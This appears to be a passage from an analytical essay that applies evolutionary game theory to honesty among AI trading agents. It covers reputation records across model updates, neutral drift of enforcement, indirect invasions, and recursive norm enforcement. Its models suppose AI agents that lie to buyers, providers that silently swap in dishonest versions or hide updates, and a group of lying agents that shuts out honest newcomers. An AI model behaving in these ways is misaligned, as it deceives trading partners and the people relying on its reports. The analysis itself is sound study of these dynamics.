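*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) models agents who decide whom to help according to their own opinions, while observers judge them for it. If a single observer watches each interaction, opinions are statistically independent, and no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable. Whatever a helper thinks of the recipient, helping requires the same sacrifice and brings the same average gain in reputation. If the gain is worth the sacrifice, an agent does best to help everyone, and if it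 isn't, to help no one. Selective help is equally good only when the two balance exactly, and then every possible mutant strategy does as well as the residents' strategy.

A mutant that ignores reputations can also enter the population. If residents help 90% of their partners and refuse the 10% they think badly of, a mutant that helps a random 90% looks the same to the residents and earns the same, even as it becomes more common. Among trading agents, this mutant would refuse about as many deals as everyone else but no longer base its refusals on which partners lie.

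Norms can be stable when agents agree more in their opinions of each other. Murase and Hilbe measure agreement as the chance that one agent thinks well of a third if a second does. Under *Stern Judging*, agents approve of helping the good and refusing to help the bad, and disapprove of the opposite. By their equations, this norm is stable only if agreement is above about 67%, given the example's b and c and a 2% chance of misjudgement. When 100 agents all watched every interaction but judged it separately, each disagreement about one agent led to disagreements about those who dealt with it. Agreement was only 50% as a result, though gossip can raise it.

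A more lenient norm, *Simple Standing*, condemns only a refusal to help a good agent. Agreement then reaches about 98%, but when errors are rare the norm is stable only if b is less than about twice c, and in the example game b is three times c. At that ratio, a good reputation is so valuable that an agent does better to help a partner it considers bad than to risk being condemned by an observer who considers that partner good.

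Rating sites handle disagreement by averaging. Mun, Le and Baek (2024), in *Making public reputation out of private assessments*, found that averaging helps a population recover from errors but removes the penalty for judging badly. When agents acted on their own opinions, a mutant with slightly different standards treated its partners differently from everyone else and earned less. With averaging, a rare mutant's opinion barely changed the scores, and because it acted on the same scores as the others, it earned the same. Mutants that acted differently on those scores still earned less. An average rating could therefore keep out liars but let in agents that are careless about whom they approve of.

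### Carrying a record across an update

In these models, an agent's policy stays the same while its record builds up, but an AI agent's policy may change. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) points out that a provider can silently replace the model behind an unchanged advertisement. The protocols that agents use to find and call one another, such as Agent2Agent, have no field for how reliable an agent is or how recent the evidence is. Whoever runs a market that does keep records has to decide what happens to them after an update.

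Suppose first that an agent keeps its record when it is updated. A sales agent has 200 clean deals when its developer releases a version that lies in every deal, and buyers catch one lie in five. Over the next 50 deals they catch about ten lies, so the agent's record shows 240 clean deals out of 250, or 96%, which still looks good. A buyer could look only at the deals since the update, where ten of 50 contain a caught lie, but at first it would have few deals to judge by. A version that always lies has about an even chance of getting through its first three deals uncaught.

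The old record can also give the new version access to bigger deals. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that attracts more business as its score improves and its track record lengthens. In each period, it can work honestly for a fee or keep part of its clients' money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fee is 2%, a cheat can keep half the money, and starting again afterwards costs $100. An agent handling $100 would lose $50 by cheating, while one handling $1,000 would make $400, compared with $20 for honest work. But a stronger reputation is also worth more to keep, so either choice can pay better in the long run.

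### Starting again with a clean record

Wiping the record at each update would prevent undeserved trust, but it would also let a liar shed its bad reputation by releasing a new version. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem among Internet users who could change their names at will. In their model, players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma, and in every period a share α of them leaves and newcomers arrive. If names are permanent, players can sustain nearly full cooperation by punishing anyone who misbehaved in the previous period. If players can change names at will, a cheater can return as a newcomer, so players can no longer sustain that cooperation while trusting newcomers.

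Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. At α = 0.1, established players have to defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers, which is just enough to make an old name worth keeping. This lowers the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better.

For AI agents, resets would add to ordinary departures. If updates raised the share of new names from 10% to 20% per period, the average payoff under the same formula would be about 0.89, so the loss would rise from about 5% to 11%. Honest developers would owe dues again whenever they fixed a bug, and some might put off useful updates to avoid this.

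Dues of this kind would also conflict with an honesty norm, because established agents would collect them by lying to newcomers. New sellers could instead charge lower prices, an option Friedman and Resnick mention in connection with eBay, and no one would have to lie. They consider restricting newcomers to small deals less efficient, because it wastes value that a lower price would pass to the partner. An entry fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may also keep out honest participants who are poor.

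Friedman and Resnick instead propose a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. An intermediary gives each participant only one per market, and everyone distrusts participants without one. Encryption can prevent the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom. Newcomers then no longer have to accept poor treatment until they earn trust, and players can again cooperate fully except when they make mistakes.

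### Identifiers and version records

For AI agents, it would make sense to assign the permanent identifier to the firm responsible for the agent and to keep a separate record for each version under that identifier. A firm then could not escape its past record by releasing an update, and buyers could see what each version had done.

Existing systems provide only part of this. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting identifier that clients can attach feedback to. But Gatta and colleagues note that it does not tie that identifier to an accountable person or firm, so whoever controls the agent can abandon it and register another.

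Mittal proposes that agents advertise a version number, test results and an expiry date, and that any version change cancel the earlier evidence and trigger new tests. This fits the two-level arrangement well, but it gives providers a reason to hide updates, since announcing one means losing a good record. The tests are also better at detecting incompetence than dishonesty. A sales agent may answer correctly when the buyer already knows the answer, and still lie about a faulty batch.

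Signed proofs of which software an agent is running would make updates harder to hide. But *Governable Individuals* (2026) points out that such proofs apply to a particular build, and an agent that keeps learning after release soon differs from the checked build. Its behaviour would change while its version number stayed the same.

A market could keep part of an agent's record after an update. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests replacing the single score with signed credentials for particular kinds of work, so an update could cancel some and leave others in force. It also suggests limiting the value of transactions for less trusted agents. After an update, these limits would work like dues, though restricting an agent to small deals is a less efficient form of dues.

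How much of an agent's record should survive depends on how much its behaviour has changed. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes measuring this by replacing the underlying model, keeping the rest of the agent the same, and checking whether its behaviour changes more than it normally does between runs of one model. To be useful for judging honesty, the tests would have to include situations in which lying is profitable. Asking the new version about its principles would not be enough because, as *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) notes, a system can correctly recall how it is supposed to rank its values and still act against that ranking. Reading an agent's rules instead of its record would also help only if the agent follows them.

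## How does enforcement decay when nobody is lying?

Suppose the bicycle maker's suppliers have all been honest for years. Its purchasing agent still compares every stock figure with what arrives and never finds a false one. A competitor's agent has stopped comparing and does just as well. In the example game both would earn 20 per partnership, because an honest conditional cooperator (an *enforcer*) behaves differently from an unconditional truth-teller only after it catches a lie.

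The share of truth-tellers therefore rises and falls by neutral drift. If it rises far enough, lying becomes profitable, and liars that could not have entered a population of enforcers can spread. This is an *indirect invasion*, in which a mutant that earns only as much as the residents drifts in first, and its presence gives a second mutant an advantage. Monitoring the market for lies would not detect the first stage, because every report would still be true.

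### How many agents can stop checking

Let u be the share of unconditional truth-tellers, and suppose that nearly all the other agents are enforcers. Every honest agent earns (b − c)/(1 − δ). A rare liar collects b in every round from a truth-teller. From an enforcer that catches every lie, it collects b only once. Lying is profitable if

u · b/(1 − δ) + (1 − u) · b > (b − c)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives bδu > bδ − c, or

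u > 1 − c/(bδ).

At δ = 0.9 the threshold is 63%. Slightly more than a third of the agents can protect all the others, but if fewer enforce, a liar earns more than an honest agent.

Longer partnerships hardly raise this threshold. Even if partnerships went on almost forever, it would rise only to 1 − c/b, or 67%, because a liar that finds a truth-teller also gets to exploit it for longer. Poor detection lowers the threshold much more. If enforcers catch each lie with probability q, the condition becomes

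u > 1 − c(1 − δ + δq)/(bδq).

| Share of lies that enforcers catch | Share of truth-tellers above which lying is profitable |
|---|---|
| 100% | 63% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 20% | 48% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 5.6% | 0% |

Drift reaches the threshold sooner in a smaller population. Suppose that half the agents enforce and that each agent in the next generation copies a random member of this one. The share of enforcers then typically changes by about 5 percentage points per generation in a population of 100, but by only half a point in a population of 10,000. Each time a lone truth-teller appears among 99 enforcers, it has roughly a 1 in 63 chance of multiplying to 63 before its line dies out.

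### What happens past the threshold

Liars can spread once truth-tellers pass 63%, but they don't necessarily take over. They take 10 from a truth-teller and only 1 from an enforcer, so an outbreak of lying hurts truth-tellers most and gives enforcers an advantage over them. Under the replicator dynamics, with certain detection, the share of enforcers x_E changes at the rate

x_E · x_L · (18x_E − 1),

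where x_L is the share of liars. While there are liars about, enforcers therefore gain ground as long as they make up more than 1/18 of the population, or 5.6%. The table shows what happens when a handful of liars enter a very large population at different stages of decay.

| Truth-tellers at the start | Liars at their peak | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4% | Liars die out, leaving 46% enforcers |
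| 90% | 79% | Liars die out, leaving 99% enforcers |
| 95% | 100% | Liars take over |

If enforcement has decayed only slightly, it therefore recovers after a small outbreak of lying. If it has decayed further, it still recovers, but only after most agents have become liars. At that point, bad luck could easily eliminate the last enforcers in a small population.

This recovery requires that checking not reduce the enforcers' payoff. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014) studied the same three-way contest between enforcers, unconditional cooperators and defectors. Their enforcers played *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. With no deduction from tit-for-tat's payoff, the population almost always settled on a mix of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, and the defectors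 died out. When the researchers deducted any amount from that payoff, however small, defectors took over.

### When drift becomes selection

Checking a partner's reports takes computing time and may require paying an inspector. Suppose it lowers an enforcer's payoff by 0.01 per round. Among honest agents, the enforcer then earns 19.9 per partnership and the truth-teller earns 20, so selection increases the truth-teller's share instead of leaving it to drift. Checking still saves an agent 9 whenever it meets a liar, but it is worthwhile only if more than about 1.1% of partners are liars. If checking lowers the payoff by 0.1 per round, more than 10% of partners must be liars.

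Liars can take over such a population, rather than settling at a share just large enough to make checking worthwhile, because they recover only after most agents have stopped enforcing. Suppose that 90% of agents enforce at first, a few lie, and checking takes very little effort. While most agents enforce, the liars dwindle to almost nothing. They start to recover when truth-tellers pass 63%, but there are so few liars left that by the time they regain their original share, only about 2% of agents still enforce. Enforcers need 5.6%, so the liars take over. Making checking easier does not help, because it slows the loss of enforcement but also gives the liars longer to dwindle.

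Van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, proved a more general result about strategies represented as simple machines, where each internal state slightly lowers the strategy's payoff. An unconditional truth-teller needs one state, "report truthfully". An enforcer needs a second, "refuse to deal", which it never enters among honest partners. No strategy with an unused state can be an equilibrium, because a mutant without that state gets a slightly higher payoff.

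Cooperation can still be neutrally stable if agents use the punishing state in ordinary play. Van Veelen and García proved that such a strategy has to start with defection. In the example game, an agent could keep the punishing state in use by opening each partnership with a lie, then telling the truth, and returning to the opening lie whenever its partner lied. Two such agents would earn 18 rather than 20, and they would break the first part of the honesty norm with every new partner. Even these strategies are open to indirect invasion. If each state lowers an agent's payoff by any amount, always defecting is the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

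False accusations have a larger effect than a small checking cost. At the 5% rate used earlier, a truth-teller among enforcers earns about 13.8, while the enforcers earn 10.65. As truth-tellers become more common, they lose fewer partners to false accusations. Once they fill the population, they earn 20, while a rare enforcer among them earns 13.8. Even if enforcers caught every lie, liars would have to make up about 41% of such a population for enforcement to be worthwhile.

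Tit-for-tat has a similar problem when players make mistakes, because one accidental defection sets off a long series of retaliations. Unconditional cooperators avoid this. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports that they can therefore easily invade a population that plays tit-for-tat, and that defectors then quickly undermine the cooperators.

### The theorems and what they cover

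Several theorems show that adding more types to the example game doesn't remove its instability, so the instability isn't just an accident of which three types were chosen.

In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1987), Boyd and Lorberbaum challenged the political scientist Robert Axelrod's conclusion that reciprocal cooperation is evolutionarily stable. A pure strategy is a fixed rule with no randomness. Their definition of stability differs slightly from the one used so far, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* explains. Under their definition, if a mutant ties with the residents when it meets them, the residents must also do at least as well as the mutant against every third strategy. This allows for two different mutants arriving together.

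Enforcers pass this test in the three-type game because they do better than truth-tellers against liars. They fail if the game also includes an agent that lies in the first round and tells the truth afterward. An enforcer drops this partner after one round and ends with −1, while a truth-teller stays and earns 17 on average. If a few agents of each kind arrive together, the truth-tellers earn more than the enforcers, so their share rises through selection rather than luck.

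Although no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable, infinitely many are neutrally stable, as Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak showed in 1995. No single rare mutant can do better than a neutrally stable resident, but this gives little lasting protection. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that if another round is likely enough, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage, so no strategy is robust against such indirect invasions.

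The theorem assumes that mutants can follow any rule, so it does not apply to a market that managed to restrict its members to a few known policies. It also assumes that players make no mistakes, and it shows only that a way out of each equilibrium exists, not that a population will find it soon. It applies most directly to honesty when agents catch every lie, because players in the standard game see each other's moves. The first step is more general, because truth-tellers and enforcers tie whenever there are no lies or false accusations and checking does not lower payoffs, however many lies the enforcers would have caught.

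The theorem applies to dishonest populations too. In a population of liars, a type that opens with a lie and then copies its partner's last move can drift in, because it ties with them. Suppose another agent tells the truth for two rounds before it starts copying its partner. This agent is more patient than an enforcer, because it tells the truth again after receiving a lie. It loses 1.9 on average to an ordinary liar but earns 17 with the copying type, which becomes truthful in response to its first truthful report. The patient agent can spread once the copying type exceeds about 10% of the population.

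*In and out of equilibrium* (2010), an earlier version of the work, reports that such paths generally lead both towards more cooperation and towards less. Populations in its simulations kept moving between equilibria, and the paper concludes that populations should be somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative on average.

### Simulated populations

In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen used simulations to look for indirect invasions. Their agents were machines with any number of states. In each generation, agents met at random in pairs, and those that earned more left more copies. About one agent in 10,000 mutated per generation. A mutation could add or delete a state, change what the agent did in a state, or change which state came next. Each payoff was 1 higher than in the example game, and partnerships lasted four rounds on average.

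The simulations started with a population of defectors and moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. To find what caused each change, García and van Veelen ignored mutants that never gained a substantial share. They counted a departure from equilibrium as an indirect invasion if one or more mutants that earned the same as the residents took hold and one that earned more followed. Indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the departures in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. In a large population, a mutant that earns less than the residents rarely reaches a substantial share by luck, so most departures start with a mutant that earns the same.

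García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies would not prevent these cycles, because even a sophisticated enforcer scores the same as some other agent that behaves identically while everyone cooperates. They think the process that produces new strategies matters more than how sophisticated the strategies are.

The order of the cycle was already known from a simpler model. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) simulated finite populations with only three strategies: always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. The population went from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. Always defect was the only strategy that did strictly better than the other two when everyone else used it, yet in some cases the population spent nearly all its time at tit-for-tat. A norm can therefore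 break down repeatedly and still be in force most of the time.

The choice of three strategies may have made this result too optimistic. García and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that two of the three are cooperative, which favours cooperation from the start. When they included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, cooperation still evolved, but at a noticeably lower level. They also note that the inner workings of commercial AI agents are unlikely to become fully transparent. If so, nobody could list every deviation a market has to withstand.

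Toupo and colleagues examined a version of the same model for infinitely large populations, using the *replicator-mutator equation*. This adds steady mutation to the replicator dynamics, so that some offspring of one type become another. They allowed mutation from only one strategy to one other at a time, and tested all six cases. In each case, some combinations of mutation rate and checking cost produced a stable cycle in which cooperation was substantial and defectors never took over permanently. Under other combinations, defectors won. Even where a stable cycle existed, a population that started with too many defectors could end up with only defectors.

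Cycles arose even when the only mutation turned tit-for-tat into unconditional cooperation, which removes enforcement. A likely reason is the timing problem described above. If some agents are always giving up enforcement, it never becomes nearly universal, and defectors never become as rare. When enforcement weakens, defectors recover early, while enough enforcers remain to benefit from the outbreak.

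### Mistakes can make enforcement worthwhile

Without mistakes, a population of enforcers never has anything to punish. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that if there is always some chance of a mistake, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes make every sequence happen occasionally, so an agent that responds wrongly to a rare event earns slightly less. Both a modified version of tit-for-tat and always defecting meet the condition.

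The enforcer in the example game does not meet this condition. When an otherwise honest partner sends a false report by accident, the enforcer leaves permanently and loses about 18 in future earnings. A truth-teller overlooks the accident and stays with the partner.

A rule that requires amends does better. Under one such rule, after an accidental false report, the victim may skip its next report while the offender must still send a truthful one, and then both carry on as before. The victim earns 3 in that round by skipping its report and only 2 by sending one. The offender also does best to comply, because it can expect 17 if it makes amends at once and 15.3 if it waits a round. An unconditional truth-teller never takes the compensation, so it now earns less than the enforcers.

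However, the difference is small. If 1% of reports are false by accident, the truth-teller forgoes only about 0.09 per partnership. If checking lowers the payoff by 0.01 per round, the loss is 0.1 per partnership, enough to cancel the advantage. Both sides also have to agree that a mistake happened and who made it, which is harder if the victim has misread a true report.

Accidental errors also stabilise a norm about truthfulness. In *Tit for Tattling*, Odouard and Price (2022) modelled agents that meet a new partner in each round, choose whether to cooperate, and then give the partner a good or bad tag for others to see. A tag is truthful if it follows Stern Judging, under which defecting against an agent in bad standing earns a good tag. In the basic model, everyone soon has a good tag, so agents never have to decide how to treat a partner with a bad one. Odouard and Price call such an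 unused rule an "unexpressed trait". Agents without the rule do just as well, and so do agents that give everybody a good tag.

They fixed the model with two changes. First, observers sometimes tag agents according to whether those agents tag truthfully, which punishes those who fail to enforce the norm. Second, agents occasionally act or tag wrongly, so bad tags keep appearing and agents have to use their rules for dealing with them. With both changes, anyone who departs from the norm in acting or tagging does strictly worse. With the example's b and c, a 10% chance of being an observer and future rounds weighted by 0.9, the norm is stable if the combined error rate is above zero and below about 29%, so this system of truthful reports fails if agents never make a mistake.

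Mistakes therefore help an enforcement rule when punishing them is the most profitable response, as it is when the victim receives compensation. But they harm a rule when the punisher gives up a good partner or starts a feud. False accusations harm the example's enforcers in the same way, because each one ends a partnership that both sides wanted to keep.

### A steady supply of liars

New liars can also keep enforcement in use. If 1% of the population are always liars, an enforcer earns 0.09 more per partnership than a truth-teller, the same advantage as with accidental reports. Enforcement then no longer drifts, as long as checking reduces the enforcer's payoff by less than 0.09 per partnership.

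*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) tested this idea by varying the mutation rate in simulations where agents usually copied others that earned more but sometimes switched to a random strategy. One version had 100 agents and three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and a generous tit-for-tat that forgave one defection in ten. Cooperating cost an agent 70% of the benefit it gave the other player.

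When about 2.5% to 6% of updates were random, most agents played generous tit-for-tat and cooperated about 90% of the time. When 0.4% or fewer were random, nearly all agents defected nearly all the time. When every update was random, selection had no effect and cooperation fell to about 57%.

Tkadlec and colleagues give two reasons why an intermediate rate works best. A small, steady inflow of defectors makes generous tit-for-tat strictly better than unconditional cooperation, so the population doesn't drift away from it. New generous players also keep arriving among defectors and sometimes become numerous enough to take over.

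When a second copy of always defect replaced the unconditional cooperators, cooperation was high at every sufficiently low mutation rate, even though two of the three strategies were defectors. This is strong evidence that the unconditional cooperators had caused the collapse. It also suggests that a population with an honesty norm may be safer when its mutants are obvious liars than when they are honest agents that do not check others.

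Population size also matters. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) extended this work to populations of up to 100,000. Cooperation typically ended when reciprocators drifted into being too lenient. In a population of 1,000 under strong selection, with the cost of cooperation close to the benefit, agents cooperated nearly all the time if the mutation rate was between 0.5% and 5%. Below 0.01%, the population spent more time defecting than cooperating. Above 5%, random changes overwhelmed selection and cooperation was only partial.

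In a population of 100, more mutation shortened the periods of both cooperation and defection. Nowak's explanation is that a large population can hold a diverse mix of strategies, which slows the drift towards leniency. A small population is more exposed to chance. A few random newcomers may protect enforcement in a market with thousands of independent agents but disrupt it in a market with a hundred.

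### How the results fit together

García and van Veelen proved that indirect invasions provide a route out of every equilibrium. Tkadlec and colleagues and Nowak simulated populations in which new strategies keep arriving, measured how much time they spend in cooperation, and found that cooperation can last. These results are compatible because a population that rarely leaves cooperation and returns quickly can still spend 95% of its history there.

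The simulations also differ greatly in how often mutants appear. García and van Veelen's population of 1,024 produced about one mutant every ten generations, while Nowak's population of 1,000, with a mutation rate of 1%, produced about ten per generation. When mutants are rare, the share of agents that never punish can drift for a long time before a defector appears. Nowak's simulation almost always contains defectors, so agents that never punish earn less from the start.

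The results on mistakes are compatible with the theorems because mistakes change the game. Boyd and Lorberbaum's argument relies on ties between strategies that behave identically unless something unusual happens. Many of those ties disappear if mistakes regularly cause such events. Always defecting passes the same test as the modified tit-for-tat, so mistakes can protect a dishonest population from reform as well as an honest one from decay.

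The results for rare mutations still conflict. Imhof and colleagues found that a population could spend nearly all its time at tit-for-tat, whereas Tkadlec and colleagues proved that in their three-strategy model, a large population spends virtually all its time defecting. This is probably because tit-for-tat can establish itself among defectors more easily than generous tit-for-tat can. Tit-for-tat loses to a defector only in the first round, which hardly matters in a long partnership, so even a few such players can spread. Generous tit-for-tat keeps forgiving defectors and losing to them, so it needs a larger group to get started, and such a group rarely arises by chance in a large population.

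The example game's enforcers fall between these cases, because they lose only 1 to each liar but spread only once they exceed 5.6% of the population. That means six agents in a population of 100 and more than 550 in a population of 10,000. The larger population loses its enforcement to drift more slowly, but if liars take over, it is much less likely to recover by chance.

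## Must honest agents also shun those who fail to enforce?

Enforcement can decay because an agent that never checks its partners earns as much as one that does. One remedy is for honest agents to refuse to deal with unconditional truth-tellers as well as liars. An agent that stopped checking would then lose partners and earn less, so agents of its kind would be much less likely to become common through luck.

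The closest published model of this remedy is the farming economy in Chassang's *Interactive Alignment*, where the norm is to share beer with humans. Chassang's results about how enforcement unravels apply to honesty almost unchanged. The result that selfish farms win in the long run does not apply, because it depends on a norm that slows the population's growth. Sharing beer leaves the population with fewer resources to expand, whereas honesty makes a population richer.

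### The farming game

Half the farms grow barley, half grow hops, and beer needs both. In each round, every farm plants a seed and then meets a random farm that grows the other crop. Each farm reads the other's rules and decides whether to trade, and they get beer only if both agree. Each farm then sends a share s of its beer to humans and invests the rest, and its chance of winning each new farm is proportional to its investment.

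In the mathematical version, a successful trade gives each farm 1 unit of beer. A selfish farm invests all of it, and a farm that shares invests 1 − s.

A farm's type specifies which commitments it has from a fixed list. The level-0 commitment is to share with humans. A farm with the level-1 rule trades only with farms that share. A farm with the level-2 rule trades only with farms that have the level-1 rule, and so on up to some highest level. A farm can also have a recursive rule, which is to trade only with farms whose commitments match its own, including this rule.

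| Farm | What it does | Nearest counterpart among trading agents |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Shares and trades with anyone | Unconditional truth-teller |
| Altruistic enforcer | Shares and refuses farms that don't | Honest conditional cooperator |
| Norm enforcer | Shares and refuses farms that lack any of its rules | Honest agent that also shuns non-enforcers |
| Selfish farm | Keeps its beer and trades with anyone | Liar |

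The farms know a partner's type before they trade, which gives them an advantage over the agents in the example game. In that game, an honest conditional cooperator can identify a liar only after losing a round to it.

### Why a chain of rules unravels from the top

Suppose every farm follows the rules at levels 0, 1 and 2. No farm has a level-3 rule, so no farm refuses a partner for ignoring level 2. A mutant that drops level 2 loses no trades and may gain some, since it now accepts partners it would have refused. It does at least as well as the residents, and nothing pushes the population back to where it was.

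Once level 2 is gone, nobody checks for level 1, so farms can drop that too. Then nobody checks for level 0, and a farm that stops sharing has more to invest. Chassang proves in Proposition 1 that no finite chain of this kind is stable, however long, and that a population of selfish farms is stable. A mutant that refuses selfish partners gets no beer, and one that trades with them but shares has only 1 − s to invest, while the selfish farms have 1.

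Honest conditional cooperators follow two rules. They tell the truth, and they shun liars. This system starts to break down when neutral drift replaces them with unconditional truth-tellers, which don't shun liars. A third rule, to shun agents that don't shun liars, would delay the breakdown because more rules would have to disappear before lying became profitable. But agents could drop the third rule as safely as the second.

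Researchers who study punishment among people ran into this problem earlier, and they call someone who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others a *second-order free rider*. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012) describes the same pattern, in which punishing and non-punishing cooperators earn the same until there is somebody to punish, and then the non-punishers earn more. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out in *Why People Punish Defectors* that punishing second-order free riders only moves the problem up a level, since cooperators can leave that punishing to others too.

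### A rule that refers to itself

Under the recursive rule, every level of enforcement is itself enforced. If a norm enforcer drops any of its rules, including the recursive one, it no longer matches the others, and they stop trading with it.

Suppose a small share ε of the farms are mutants and the rest are norm enforcers. A norm enforcer finds an acceptable partner with probability 1 − ε and then invests 1 − s, so on average it invests (1 − s)(1 − ε). The mutants can trade only with each other, so they invest at most ε on average. The norm enforcers do better as long as

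ε < (1 − s)/(2 − s).

If they share half their beer, they can withstand any group of mutants smaller than a third of the population (Chassang, Proposition 2).

The argument carries over to honesty if agents can read each other's rules. Let r be the earnings of an honest pair divided by those of a lying pair. In the example game two liars earn nothing, but in a real market they would still exchange some goods, so suppose that an honest pair earns 12 each and a lying pair 10 each, which makes r = 1.2. Replacing 1 − s with r gives a limit of r/(1 + r), so honest norm enforcers can withstand liars up to about 55% of the population. The limit is 50% against unconditional truth-tellers, who earn as much with each other as the residents do.

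Henrich and Boyd doubted that people follow rules like this, writing that an infinite series of punishments for failing to punish "seems like a mathematical trick". Software agents can be given such a rule in one sentence. Chassang's norm enforcers have a written principle that tells them to reject partners who aren't selective about their own partners, "including a rule like this one". An agent that can read another's rules doesn't have to check each further level of the series.

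Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, found that penalizing those who fail to enforce may be necessary. In Perc's model, members of a population pay into a common fund for punishing offenders. The system lasts only if it also punishes those who cooperate without paying in, and does so enough to keep them from prevailing.

The recursive rule is hard to introduce, because the first agent to adopt it must refuse almost everyone, including honest agents that have never heard of it. In the example game, it would give up 20 with each honest agent it refused. Agents that follow the rule earn more than ordinary honest agents only once over half the population has adopted it.

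The rule also protects whatever norm it is attached to. Farms that kept all their beer and refused any farm with different rules would repel rare mutants too. A group of agents that lied to customers could use the same rule to keep honest newcomers out.

Under a less rigid version, an agent refuses only partners who lack one of its own commitments and accepts those with additional ones. A developer could then improve on the norm without its agents losing their partners. Proposition 2 holds for both versions.

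### Why selfish farms still win in the long run

Proposition 2 concerns one small group of mutants in an enormous population. In a finite population, mutants keep arriving, and occasionally one takes over by luck. Economists therefore also ask which states are *stochastically stable*, meaning that the fraction of time the population spends in them over the long run does not shrink to zero as mutations become very rare.

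When mutations are very rare, nearly all the farms are of one type nearly all the time. Every so often a mutant takes over, and the population changes type. With two types, norm enforcers E and selfish farms S, and mutations equally common in both directions, the enforcers' share of the long run is

φ(E among S)/(φ(E among S) + φ(S among E)),

where φ is the fixation probability of a single mutant.

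To find these probabilities, suppose that k of the N farms are selfish. Each finds a selfish partner with probability k/N and invests 1, so their total investment is proportional to k². The N − k enforcers invest a total proportional to (1 − s)(N − k)². One farm closes at random, and a new one takes its place with a type drawn in proportion to these totals. The chance that the number of selfish farms falls, divided by the chance that it rises, is then

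(1 − s)(N − k)/k.

When selfish farms are rare, this ratio is well above 1 and their number tends to fall. At s = 1/2 it drops below 1 once they exceed a third of the population, and from then on they tend to take over. Combining the ratios for every k from 1 to N − 1 gives Chassang's formula for a lone selfish farm, which appeared earlier, and its counterpart for a lone enforcer:

φ(S among E) = (2 − s)^−(N−1)

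φ(E among S) = ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N−1)

The enforcers' share of the long run is therefore

(1 − s)^(N−1)/(1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)).

For 10 farms that share half their beer, a lone enforcer takes over a selfish population with a probability of 1 in 19,683. A lone selfish farm takes over a population of enforcers with a probability of 2.6%, which is 512 times as high, so enforcers make up the population only about 0.2% of the time. That fraction approaches zero as the population grows, and in this sense norm enforcement is stochastically unstable under Proposition 3.

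Both types are hard to displace once common, but selfish farms need to reach only a third of the population to gain the advantage, while enforcers need two thirds.

### Why honesty can do better

For an honesty norm with readable rules, r again replaces 1 − s, and the honest agents' share of the long run becomes r^(N−1)/(1 + r^(N−1)).

| Earnings of a pair that follows the norm, relative to a pair that ignores it (r) | Norm enforcers' share of the long run, 10 agents | Norm enforcers' share of the long run, 100 agents |
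|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (farms that share half) | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| 0.8 | 12% | almost 0% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 84% | almost 100% |

A norm that benefits the group is favoured in the long run, and more strongly in a larger population. Proposition 3 therefore gives no reason to expect an honesty norm to fail.

These figures leave out unconditional truth-tellers. Among 10 honest agents that shun only liars, a lone truth-teller has a 1 in 10 chance of taking over, and liars can then spread easily. If the honest agents shun truth-tellers too, that chance falls to 1 in 512. A lone norm enforcer has about a 1 in 230 chance of taking over 10 liars, so the norm returns more easily than it disappears. Even counting direct takeovers by liars, norm enforcers would hold the population about 60% of the time. Honest agents that can identify non-enforcers therefore have good reason to shun them.

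The idea that punishment works better for norms that help the group is old. Chassang contrasts the farms with a 2003 model of altruistic punishment by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson. In that model, punishing makes an individual worse off, but groups that punish cooperate more, and their success can spread their habits to other groups. Unlike farms that share, honest agents can benefit in this way. If one trading platform is full of honest agents and another is full of liars, firms will earn more on the first and have reason to move there.

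Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion using a model without competing groups. People in this model can contribute to a joint project, free-ride on it, or stay out and earn a fixed income alone. A fourth type contributes, punishes free riders, and gives a milder punishment to contributors who don't punish. A population of these punishers is the only evolutionarily stable one if the punishment for free-riding exceeds what free riders save by not contributing, and if full cooperation earns more than staying out. The milder punishment can be arbitrarily small in a very large population, but in a small one, non-punishers could then spread by chance almost as easily as if they weren't punished.

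Because people in Fowler's model can choose not to take part, punishment can sustain only norms that leave the group better off. Honesty meets that condition, but sharing with humans does not. The farms, however, have to take part because beer needs both crops. If a farm could earn more than 1 − s by itself, it would do better than the norm enforcers.

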